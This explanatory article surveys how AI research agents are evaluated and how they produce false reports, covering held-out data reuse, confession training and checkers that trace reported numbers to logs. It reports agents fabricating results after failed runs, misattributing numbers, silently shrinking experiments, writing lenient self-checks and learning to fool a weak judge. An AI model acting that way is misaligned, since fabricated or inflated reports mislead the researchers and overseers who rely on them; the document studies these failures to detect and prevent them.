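- The evaluator scores every model on a text that nobody used during the search.
- The candidate passes if its average beats the original's by at least 0.00066 bits per byte, which a useless change would do 5 percent of the time.
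- A crashed run gets one more attempt with the same seed and counts as a failure of the candidate if it crashes again.

The original script has to run again on the new text because scores on different texts aren't comparable. This plan confirms only the five-minute result, so a claim about the full benchmark has to be confirmed on the full benchmark. At 20 GPU-hours per run, 50 runs of each version would take 2,000 GPU-hours, more than the 1,330 that the staged search took. This is another reason to combine small improvements first.

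Without a written plan, an agent can make many small choices after it has seen the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports on agents that worked on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. Reviewers rejected both papers the agents produced. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". A fixed plan would have let the reviewers separate the planned comparisons from the later ones, though it would not have made the research good.

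If the candidate fails, the researcher can't repeat the confirmation test until the candidate passes. A useless change that has a 5 percent chance of passing once has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Moving on to the runner-up creates a similar problem. To confirm five finalists, a researcher should plan all five tests in advance and make each one stricter, for example with a 1 percent error rate instead of 5 percent. If they then choose the finalist with the best confirmation score, that score is again slightly too high, so the final estimate should come from new runs.

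The report should disclose every attempt, including failed confirmations and repeated runs of the same code. Readers need the number of runs to correct a score for luck. For example, if the score is the best of ten runs and seed noise is 0.002, they can subtract about 0.003. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only briefly and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention them at all, so the researchers had to find the problem by checking the agents' work.

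### When held-out data wears out

Held-out data stops being an independent test once the researcher uses it to make decisions. If a candidate scores poorly on it, the researcher may reject that candidate, ask the agent for another and test the new one on the same data. The held-out data is then part of the selection process, and after enough rounds it becomes a second validation set.

Test scores can greatly overstate performance when an agent uses them to build new candidates. If 1,000 candidates answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, each will get about 50 percent right, and the best will score about 55 percent by luck. An agent could then combine them by reversing all the answers of every candidate that scored below 50 percent and taking a majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. The combined candidate would score about 79 percent on this test but still only 50 percent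 on new questions. An agent that builds each version on the best earlier one can also accumulate features that scored well by luck, though the effect is usually weaker.

One remedy is to reveal less about the held-out data. An evaluator that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives the agent much less to adapt to than one that returns an exact score for every task. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, restricts this feedback further. For each candidate, the evaluator compares the results on the search data and the held-out data. If they are within a set threshold of each other, it returns only the search result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. It also adds noise to the comparison, so the agent can't work out the exact held-out score by making tiny changes.

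Suppose the threshold is 0.002 bits per byte and a candidate has a gain of 0.005 on the search data. If its held-out gain is 0.004, the agent receives 0.005, which it already knew. If the held-out gain is 0.001, the agent receives roughly 0.001 and learns that the candidate doesn't generalise. The evaluator reveals new information mainly when a candidate has adapted too closely to the search data, and it returns no more results after a fixed number of such cases. The held-out data can therefore be used for many more tests than if the agent saw every held-out score.

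The reusable holdout is less useful for confirming small gains. With the same threshold, it would usually report a useless candidate's apparent gain of 0.0015 on the search data unchanged, because the held-out gain of zero differs from it by less than the threshold. A smaller threshold would need more held-out data, since random variation in the scores would otherwise constantly exceed it. The method can guide a long search, but a true gain of 0.001 still needs separate confirmation on unused data.

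The other option is to test on fresh tasks. This takes little effort if a program can generate them, as with new instances of a scheduling problem, or if new ones keep appearing, as with newly published text. It takes much more if experts have to write and check each one. New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the researcher has to run the original version on them too, and should compare the gains over that version on the old and new tasks instead of the raw scores.

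Tasks can lose their value even if nobody reuses them in a search, because new models may learn the answers in training. This happened to InnovationEval before its researchers finished writing up the results. Newer models had probably trained on data that included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, achieved the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory, so the task no longer tests whether these models can make a discovery. A new version would need a paper published after the models' training data ends.

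## How agents come to report success that did not happen

New seeds and held-out data can correct a lucky score, but they don't help if the agent's report describes an experiment that never happened. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write 135 research papers, and 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, even though the agents' instructions described what the check would cover. The most common faults were methods that didn't match the code, numbers that contradicted the evidence, and claims of work the agent hadn't done.

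### Five kinds of false report

A false report is a statement that an experiment's records contradict, whatever led the agent to write it. The simplest kind is a claim to have done work that the agent never did. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to reproduce DDIM, a method for generating images. The agent tested one of the three required configurations and skipped the comparison with other methods, but claimed to have fully validated the method.

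An agent can also do the work and then report numbers that contradict its logs. One of Lee and colleagues' agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, compared five ways of choosing measurement points. It counted the log files and found ten runs for four methods and one for the fifth, a fixed grid, but then wrote in its record of attempts that all five methods had ten seeds. That statement was false, although one run may be enough for a grid that involves no random choices.

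In other cases, the agent's report describes a different method from the one in its code. Yu and colleagues give the example of a system that was supposed to find relevant documents and then use a language model to write an answer. The language model part failed to compile, so the agent replaced it with a program that looked up matching text. The scores matched the expected ones, although no model had been trained.

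An agent may also make the task smaller without saying so. In six of Yu and colleagues' 30 runs, the agent changed the experiment to get around a technical problem, for example by making fewer passes through the training data, and didn't mention the change in the final report. In the running example, an agent could score a model on a tenth of the validation text and enter the result in the table as if it came from the full text.

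Finally, an agent can present a failure as a success. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) checked one implausibly good result against the agent's execution log and found that the experiment had failed to run. The agent had generated simulated results and based its paper on them.

These kinds overlap, and a single kind can include both fabrication and misattribution. In most of them, the fault is that the agent did not disclose what happened. A test on a tenth of the data is a reasonable pilot study if the agent reports it as one, and "the language model did not compile" is a useful result for a researcher deciding what to fix next.

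### 135 papers on unsolved problems

A paper on a question nobody has answered is hard to grade. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up would have to show. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

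Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's proposed direction, and all the conditions for success. It had to submit a new paper with its code and logs. The instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. There was no time limit, and if an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times to review and improve its work. The 135 papers took 1,943 hours to produce, or about 14 hours each.

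An LLM judge then graded each submission on integrity, completeness, and whether it met the scientist's conditions for success. Only one of the 135 was both honest and complete, and none met every condition for success. The table gives the integrity results for each agent. The last three columns count papers with each fault, and one paper can have several.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Papers that met all of them, out of 15 | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict evidence | Claimed work not done |
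|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
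| All agents | | 21 | 90 | 85 | 68 |

Less common faults included using held-out data during development (23 papers), misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) and misreported results for the baseline method (15). Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

A paper fails the integrity check if it breaks a single condition, so the 114 papers that failed are not necessarily worthless. But few of them failed only because the rule is so strict. If a paper had to meet only 90 percent of the conditions, 104 would still fail, including every paper from the bottom six agents.

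Agents differ widely, even within one company. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5 percent of the integrity conditions and Opus 5.5 met 90.4 percent, both running in the same software. LLM agents therefore need not make false reports as often as the weaker ones did. GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because the judge was also GPT-6 Astra and may score work like its own more highly. Four of the agent's papers failed, but the published categories contain only one false claim of completed work and one misuse of held-out data, so some of the failures are unexplained.

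Of the 135 papers, 128 came without adequate files or records, which made checking them harder. The missing items included training logs for each seed and dated plans written before the evaluation. Without such records, a reader has little way to tell an honest paper from a dishonest one.

### Shortcuts after a failed run

In earlier and smaller studies, many false reports began when an agent used synthetic or placeholder data instead of running a real experiment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning tasks using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An LLM judge with access to the code found that the results for eight of the ten tasks came from such data.

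The often-quoted figure of 80 percent comes from only ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The figure also applies to just one agent, with a model that is now old. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers and not the code, also noticed problems. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

Chen and colleagues' 80 percent and Lee and colleagues' 84 percent (114 of 135) measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues counted papers whose results had no real experiment behind them, while a paper in Lee and colleagues' later study could fail for a single mismatch with its code. The later study's tasks were also much longer. The two studies agree that telling an agent not to fabricate isn't enough, because Chen and colleagues' agent kept fabricating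 after being explicitly told not to.

In a pattern common in the execution logs, the agent's code fails, for example because of a runtime error or a missing software package, and the agent generates plausible results in place of real ones. It then continues to the next step without reporting the failure. The final paper has the same sections, tables and figures as one based on a successful experiment.

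Yu and colleagues found less drastic shortcuts when agents tried to reproduce published machine-learning methods. Their system, ABE-Ralph, gives the agent a structured list of the original experiment's requirements, then compares the code, logs and results with it. About 93 percent of the 30 runs executed successfully, but only 43 percent (13 runs) were free of shortcuts. An evaluator that checked only whether the program finished would have accepted about twice as many runs as it should have.

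The other 17 runs contained 33 faults in total. In 16 cases the work was incomplete, in six the agent changed the experiment without saying so, and in five it replaced an essential part of the method. In four, the experiment was so small that its result reversed the original conclusion. One of these runs tested U-Net, an image-processing model, at a scale where simpler models did better, just as a five-minute run can favour a candidate that would do worse in a longer one. In the remaining two cases, the agent saved correct numbers under the wrong names.

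Not all of these are false reports. Mislabelled numbers are clerical errors. Some of the incomplete runs stopped because the processor ran out of memory or the time limit expired, which is a problem only if the agent claims to have finished. The count also depends on ABE-Ralph's own checks, since a run had to pass all of them to be classed as clean.

A legitimate fix for a memory shortage can differ only slightly from one that leads to a false report. Suppose a batch of 32 images, each 256 by 256 pixels, doesn't fit in memory. An agent could shrink the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which makes the code run but removes 94 percent of the pixels and changes the experiment. It could instead process the images in four groups of eight and combine the results before updating the model, which takes longer but keeps the image size and batch size the same. ABE-Ralph is designed to allow only the second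 kind of fix.

Yu and colleagues also put the same requirements in Claude Code's prompt. It often removed parts of the model or reduced the image resolution anyway when the code was slow or didn't fit together. A requirement in a prompt therefore seems less effective than one that a separate program checks.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) follows four research projects in which six LLM agents handled steps such as planning and evaluation, and Claude Code did the programming. Three of the projects failed. One of these was meant to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a program that plans by searching through possible actions. After completing 1 percent of the training steps, the agent ran into time limits, treated the slow training as an error, and rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method, so the code no longer tested the original idea.

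The fourth project produced a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-written research, and it passed the organisers' code audit. Even in this project, the evaluation agent overlooked faulty output until a person intervened, and people edited the draft to tone down its claims.

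Trehan and Chopra traced some of the false claims of success to the evaluation agent relying on summaries from the programming stage instead of the raw logs. If a summary contains a false claim that training succeeded, an agent that reads only the summary can repeat it without inventing anything. In the running example, an agent that writes the morning report from its own overnight notes could do the same. Trehan and Chopra recommend having the evaluation agent work from the raw output.

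### How 41 out of 41 can be wrong

Agents check their own work, but often with checks that can't find the relevant mistake. Lee and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a setting, 6 and 7. The program it wrote to launch the experiments left out the four runs at 6.

Fable 5 then wrote a program to check whether all the experiments had finished. The checker took its list of expected runs from the launch program, looked for the output of each one, and reported 41 of 41 complete. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews, so nobody ran the four missing experiments.

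The checker worked as written, but it compared the finished runs with the launch list when it should have compared them with the plan. It therefore could not detect an experiment that was missing from the launch list. It could still detect crashed runs, which made it look reliable. If the rest of the launch list matched the plan, a checker based on the plan would have reported 41 of 45.

The same problem can arise in the running example. Suppose the researcher asks for 50 confirmation runs with seeds 1001 to 1050, but the agent's loop stops at 1049, a common programming error. If the checker uses the same loop, it will report that every run has finished. The researcher can avoid this by writing the list of required runs to a file before the agent starts and having the checker read that file.

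Other checks fail because they test only superficial features. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.8 searched its paper for formatting errors, unfinished passages and outdated phrases. It found none and reported that every check had passed. More than 300 steps later, it found that a table listed 17 features of its method while the text gave the number as 27. In its last two passes, it read the finished paper from beginning to end and found nine substantial errors that the keyword searches had missed.

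Lee and colleagues examined the full records of 64 of the agents' runs and found such lenient self-checking in 58 of them. An LLM first suggested where the problem occurred, and three of the researchers then checked each suggestion. The sample contained no runs from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem may be less common in newer agents. All six runs without lenient checks came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the only agent in the sample with papers that passed the integrity check. This fits the idea that stricter self-checking leads to more honest papers, but other differences between the agents could also explain it.

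In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent also reduced the scope of the work without permission. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but didn't go back to fix it. This second behaviour doesn't always lead to a false report. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method for modelling materials beat the baseline in one test but did worse than the baseline on three other materials and when trained on all the data. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote a paper that acknowledged these failures, so a reader could see that it had missed the scientist's targets.

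Giving agents more time doesn't seem to solve the problem. When two agents worked on the same task, the one that ran longer usually met fewer of the integrity conditions. Lee and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, here the share of pairs in which the longer-running agent did better minus the share in which it did worse. The average was −0.31, so if there were no ties, the longer-running agent did worse in about two thirds of the pairs. The main reason is probably that the slowest agents were also among the weakest. For runs by the same agent on different tasks, the value was −0.02, or effectively zero.

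### How well the proposed causes are supported

Studies by Chen, Yu, Trehan and their colleagues all found that technical failures trigger many false reports. But these failures can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues imposed no time limit and supplied up to eight high-end processors for the tasks that needed them, and most of the papers still failed the integrity check. Technical failures also don't explain why an agent hides a failure instead of reporting it.

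One proposed cause is that training rewards work that looks finished. Trehan and Chopra suspect reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If people rate a complete and optimistic report higher than an honest account of a failed run, the model may learn to write the optimistic report. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar cause, but neither study tested this explanation.

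An experiment in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives some support to the idea that training contributes to false reporting. The researchers trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. During training, the weak judge's ratings of the model's answers rose, while a stronger evaluator's ratings fell. A model can therefore learn from its rewards to produce work that looks better than it is. However, the researchers chose a judge with known weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the false reporting in commercial agents comes from their training.

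A second explanation is that agents lose track of what they were supposed to do. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long project exceeds this limit, the software often replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "use all three configurations", the agent may test only one and report that it has finished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents lost explicit instructions in this way. In Trehan and Chopra's projects, the programming agent made up new settings instead of looking up the planned ones and forgot how its own earlier functions worked.

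These observations show that lost context causes mistakes, but not how many false reports it causes. If it were the main cause, an agent's longer runs should contain more integrity failures than its shorter ones. Lee and colleagues found almost no such relationship, although differences between the tasks could have hidden it. A better test would be to give the same agent the same task several times and change only how much of the earlier record it could see.

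The third explanation is that an agent's checks repeat the mistakes in its work. This is the best supported in individual cases, because anyone can read Fable 5's checker and see why it missed the four runs. Its overall importance is less clear, because the 58 runs with lenient self-checking include many superficial checks and hasty conclusions, and Lee and colleagues don't separate out the checks that copied an earlier mistake.

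These causes need different remedies. If an agent has lost an instruction, the researcher can keep the requirements in a file and have the agent reread it before each step. If a checker copies the launch list, the researcher can replace the list. If the model has learned to hide failures, neither remedy will be enough, and the training may need to change.

### Training models to admit failures

OpenAI trains a model to write a separate report, called a confession, about its own answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list all the instructions it should have followed and report whether it followed each one and anything it was unsure about. A different model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it failed to follow an instruction.

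In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it hadn't met the requirement. The false labels are much like a false entry in a results table, and the confession would lead a reader to check them.

OpenAI tested the confession method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with a violation. Anyone who wants to rely on confessions needs to know what share of violations the model hides, which would be about 9 percent if it broke instructions in half of the cases and 22 percent if it did so in a fifth.

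In the experiment with the weak judge, the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. This happened even though the same kind of weak judge graded the confessions, and the model could have learned to fool it there too. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the judge.

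In the running example, a researcher could ask the agent for a confession after every run, stating whether it trained for the full five minutes, used the whole validation text and left the evaluator unchanged. This should work best when the agent itself has recorded the problem, as the agents in InnovationEval did with their repeated runs.

Confessions would work less well for mistakes that the agent hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made an error. Fable 5 would probably have confessed to nothing after its checker reported 41 of 41, because an agent misled by a faulty checker makes the same error in an honest confession as in its paper.

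Confessions also don't prevent the violation. If an agent admits that it used a tenth of the validation text, someone still has to run the test again. OpenAI describes the method as a small proof of concept and has not shown that the results hold for research projects that last many hours. But a truthful admission at the end of a run takes far less time to read than the code and logs, and the researcher can use it to decide where to look first.

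### When one result depends on another

A small rate of false reports becomes a serious problem when an agent builds each step on the one before. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are correct is pⁿ. For 20 steps, each 95 percent reliable, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps all correct | 20 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct |
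|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable per step to have a 90 percent chance of getting all 20 steps right. At 95 percent, it completes an average of about 12 steps before the first error or the end of the chain. If later steps depend on the faulty one, the researcher may have to repeat them too, even if the agent carried them out perfectly.

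In the running example, the steps could be a series of accepted changes to the training script. Suppose the agent wrongly reports that a new attention layer lowers the score, and then spends the night tuning the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers around it. Each later measurement may be accurate, but the best settings with the useless layer may not be the best ones without it. In one of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects, an error in the baseline code similarly led the agent to simplify the experiment repeatedly instead of fixing the error.

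The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Yu and colleagues found no faults in 13 runs, while the rest averaged almost two each. This clustering raises the chance that a whole chain is correct. For example, suppose half of all projects are easy and have no errors, while the steps in the other half are 90 percent reliable. The average reliability is still 95 percent, but the chance that all 20 steps are correct is now 56 percent. For the hard projects, the chance is only 12 percent, much lower than the average reliability suggests.

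The formula also ignores errors that the agent finds and fixes. If a check catches 80 percent of the errors at each step and the agent then corrects them, the reliability per step rises from 95 to 99 percent, and the chance that all 20 steps are correct rises from 36 to 82 percent. But a check that shares the agent's mistake, like Fable 5's, won't catch that mistake however often it runs.

The timing of the researcher's checks also matters. Suppose an outside check shows with certainty whether a block of steps is correct, and the agent repeats the whole block if it isn't. If the check comes only after all 20 steps, the agent needs an average of 2.8 attempts, or about 56 steps. If the check comes after every five steps, each block needs an average of 1.3 attempts, and the agent completes the project in about 26 steps. The researcher checks about five blocks instead of three full chains, but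 each check covers only a quarter as much work.

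## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

Outside reviewers often check the numbers in an agent's report first, because they can compare them with the agent's files. The easiest way is to search the files for each reported value. This catches some invented numbers but misses real numbers that the agent has attributed to the wrong experiment.

### Why finding the number isn't enough

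Suppose an agent trains three image classifiers, and its logs contain the following results.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 |
| Wide | 0.87 |
| Attention | 0.83 |

In its paper, the agent reports an accuracy of 0.87 for the attention model. That value appears in the logs, so a program that checks only for its presence accepts the claim. But the 0.87 came from the wide model. A reader who adopts the attention model because of this paper gets four points less accuracy than they expect.

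The presence check gets weaker as the files grow. Suppose they contain 1,000 accuracies spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.00. With two decimal places, there are only about 50 possible values, so almost any invented accuracy will match one in the files. With four decimal places, there are about 5,000, and a randomly invented value has about an 18 percent chance of a match. Reporting more digits therefore makes fabrication easier to detect, but it doesn't help with misattribution, because a number copied from the wrong run still matches exactly.

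### Misattributed numbers outnumber missing ones

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often agent-written papers report numbers that come from the wrong source or have no source. They labelled by hand 256 numbers from 18 papers in *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of 135 agent-written papers. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The annotators traced 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only 6 had no source in the files.

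Of the unsupported numbers, 89 percent were misattributed. The sample overrepresented some kinds of claim, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 81 percent. A presence check accepted 95 percent of the unsupported numbers in the first part of the sample and 87 percent in the second.

One agent reported an average error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from another run. Another gave its proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. In a third case, the paper reported that a quantum program grew by a factor of 1.57, but the matching value in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. This match looks like a coincidence, so the 47 may include a few numbers that the agent made up. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so they aren't necessarily made up.

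Two members of the research team labelled the claims and agreed on 94 percent of the 48 that both examined. One of them also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels and gave the same answer for only 15. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the study may slightly undercount misattribution. The evidence covers one benchmark, and the split could differ for agents that work in other fields or save fewer files.

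### How the checker traces a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that looks for the right source instead of just the right value. It contains no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The checker first extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many things. For each remaining number, it keeps the surrounding 160 characters as context if the number is in ordinary text, or the row label, column header and caption if it is in a table.

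To trace a reported number, the check searches the result files for values that round to it. A logged 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04 percent. The search leaves out the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it. It also leaves out large blocks of raw data.

Next, the checker scores how well the words around each match fit the words around the claim:

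score = words in both / √(words in either × words in the claim)

Suppose the words in the false claim about the attention model are "attention", "model", "test" and "accuracy". The only entry with the value 0.87 has the words "wide", "model", "test" and "accuracy". The claim and the entry share three words and contain five different words between them, so the score is 3 / √(5 × 4), or 0.67. The checker requires only 0.12, so the false claim passes this step.

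The last step compares the claim with decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different numbers. The checker makes ten decoys by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, and it certifies the claim only if the claim scores higher than all of them. One decoy for 0.87 is 0.83, the attention model's real accuracy. Its words match the claim perfectly, so it scores 1 and beats the false claim. The checker does not certify 0.87, and a person has to look at it. If the agent had correctly reported 0.83, the claim would have scored 1, the best decoy would have scored 0.67, and the checker would have certified the claim.

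The decoys catch this mistake partly by luck. If the real accuracies had been 0.84 for the attention model and 0.80 for the baseline, no decoy would have matched them, and the checker would have certified the false 0.87.

The scoring step alone can be enough to reject a wrong match when the claim and the match have less wording in common. In one of the real papers, an agent reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in its files. The best match was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker didn't certify it. A correct claim of 0.8749 in the same sample scored 0.38, higher than all its decoys.

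### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The annotators traced 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified, a precision of 92 percent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling any claims. On papers they set aside until the end, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

Most of this precision comes from the word scores, which raised it from 77 to 92 percent. The decoys did not raise it further on the labelled claims. But when the researchers altered numbers to make them wrong, the checker certified 18.9 percent of them without the decoy test and 1.3 percent with it. The decoys therefore mainly protect against invented numbers, which were rare in the sample.

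The checker certifies only about 23 percent of reported results, so it would leave about 77 of every 100 uncertified. Based on the labels from the final sample, about 44 of those 77 (57 percent) would be traceable. A reader who treated all 77 as false would reject about 44 supported results to catch about 33 unsupported ones. In the earlier sample, the traceable share of uncertified results was even higher, at 72 percent.

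Many of the misses have ordinary causes that aren't evidence against the agent. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words don't describe the one being traced, which lowers the score. Sometimes an unrelated log line with the same value scores higher than the right entry.

Because coverage is so low, the checker saves a person only a modest amount of work. At two minutes per number, checking all 100 results would take 200 minutes, and checking the 77 uncertified ones would still take 154. An LLM could reduce this further, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim with its context and the three best-matching entries, the same evidence the annotators had. The table compares the methods on 129 results not used to tune them, of which 94 were traceable.

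| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of all traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence check | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| LLM verifier | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and LLM both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The checker and the LLM have the same precision here, 89 percent, and the LLM finds far more of the traceable claims. But of the 53 unsupported numbers in the whole study, the LLM accepted 19 and the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, which is the kind of error that matters most in these papers.

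A researcher can use both checks. Numbers that both accept need little further attention, since 51 of 52 such claims were traceable. The LLM can then sort the rest for a person to review. When it called an uncertified claim traceable, it was right about 80 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to decide what to read first but not to settle whether a claim is traceable.

The checker is less suitable for comparing agents. On 99 of the benchmark's papers, it certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 17 percent from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker certified about half of the labelled traceable claims both for Sol and for the other agents. But they had deliberately filled about 40 percent of their sample with certified claims,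 which makes those two rates more similar. The checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so to certify 76 percent of a paper's numbers, it must find a far larger share than usual in that paper. Part of the gap may come from clearer labels in the result files or from sentences with fewer numbers.

### Recording the source while writing

The checker has to work out a number's source from nearby words because the agent didn't record it. An agent could instead have a program insert each value from the result file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most misattribution. Inserting values this way would prevent copying errors, but the agent could still point the program to the wrong row, so someone has to check both the value and the row it came from.

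*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) proposes storing every claim as a separate record. If an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, the record contains that sentence, the log it relies on, and the exact row and value. A checking program compares the number in the sentence with the logged value and adds a verdict such as "unsupported". If the agent later corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict are kept. A reviewer can then look up every unsupported claim in the final paper instead of reading thousands of model calls. The paper presents only a design and doesn't test how many errors it would catch.

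A record of sources can still be incomplete or wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four measures of claim-level auditability. Provenance coverage is how many claims have recorded evidence, and provenance soundness is whether that evidence supports them. Contradiction transparency is whether conflicting evidence is visible, and audit effort is how much work a reader must do to check the claims. An agent that linked every number to a log line, but took half of those lines from the wrong run, would have perfect coverage and poor soundness.

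Google has built a working system around this idea. Its Chain-of-Evidence standard, which Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, introduce, requires a recorded path from every claim to its source. The type of source depends on the claim:

- A citation must lead to a real publication whose content fits the description.
- A number must lead to a recorded output, such as a log line.
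- A description of a method must lead to the code that implements it.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that have their own evidence.

Science One, an experimental agent that carries out a study from the literature search to the finished paper, applies the standard. According to *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), the system keeps the evaluator's raw output in a read-only record, so the writing agent can't change a score to fit the text.

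Before writing any prose, Science One makes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that names its source. A program checks that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run. An LLM then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the agent revises the outline. After Science One writes the paper, a claim verifier compares each number with the log line in its tag. The agent corrects or removes sentences that fail and deletes the tags from the finished text, so readers need the underlying records to trace claims to their sources.

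Meng and colleagues report that 627 of 639 numbers in 15 papers matched their tagged log lines. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". The researchers estimate that about 99 percent of the numbers really matched.

The verifier accepts differences of up to 5 percent, so the 98 percent match rate shows that the reported numbers are close to those in the tagged log lines. It is little evidence that the agent chose the right lines. In the example with the three classifiers, the verifier would accept 0.87 for the attention model even if the tag pointed to the correct line, which has 0.83. It would also accept 0.87 if the tag pointed to the wide model's line. The separate check on the main score could catch either mistake, but it doesn't cover every number in a table.

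### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit that works on papers from any system, with or without tags. It consists of four checks:

- **Score verification** runs the submitted code again and compares the result with the score in the paper.
- **Specification violation** uses a majority vote of LLM judges to find code that breaks the task's rules, for example by exploiting the evaluator.
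- **Reference verification** looks up every cited work in academic databases.
- **Method-code alignment** uses LLM judges to compare the paper's description of the method with the code.

The audit covered 15 papers from each of five systems, which all worked on the same five computer-systems problems with the same language model. Score verification covered only 12 papers per system because the score for one problem depends on machine speed.

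| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Nonexistent references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

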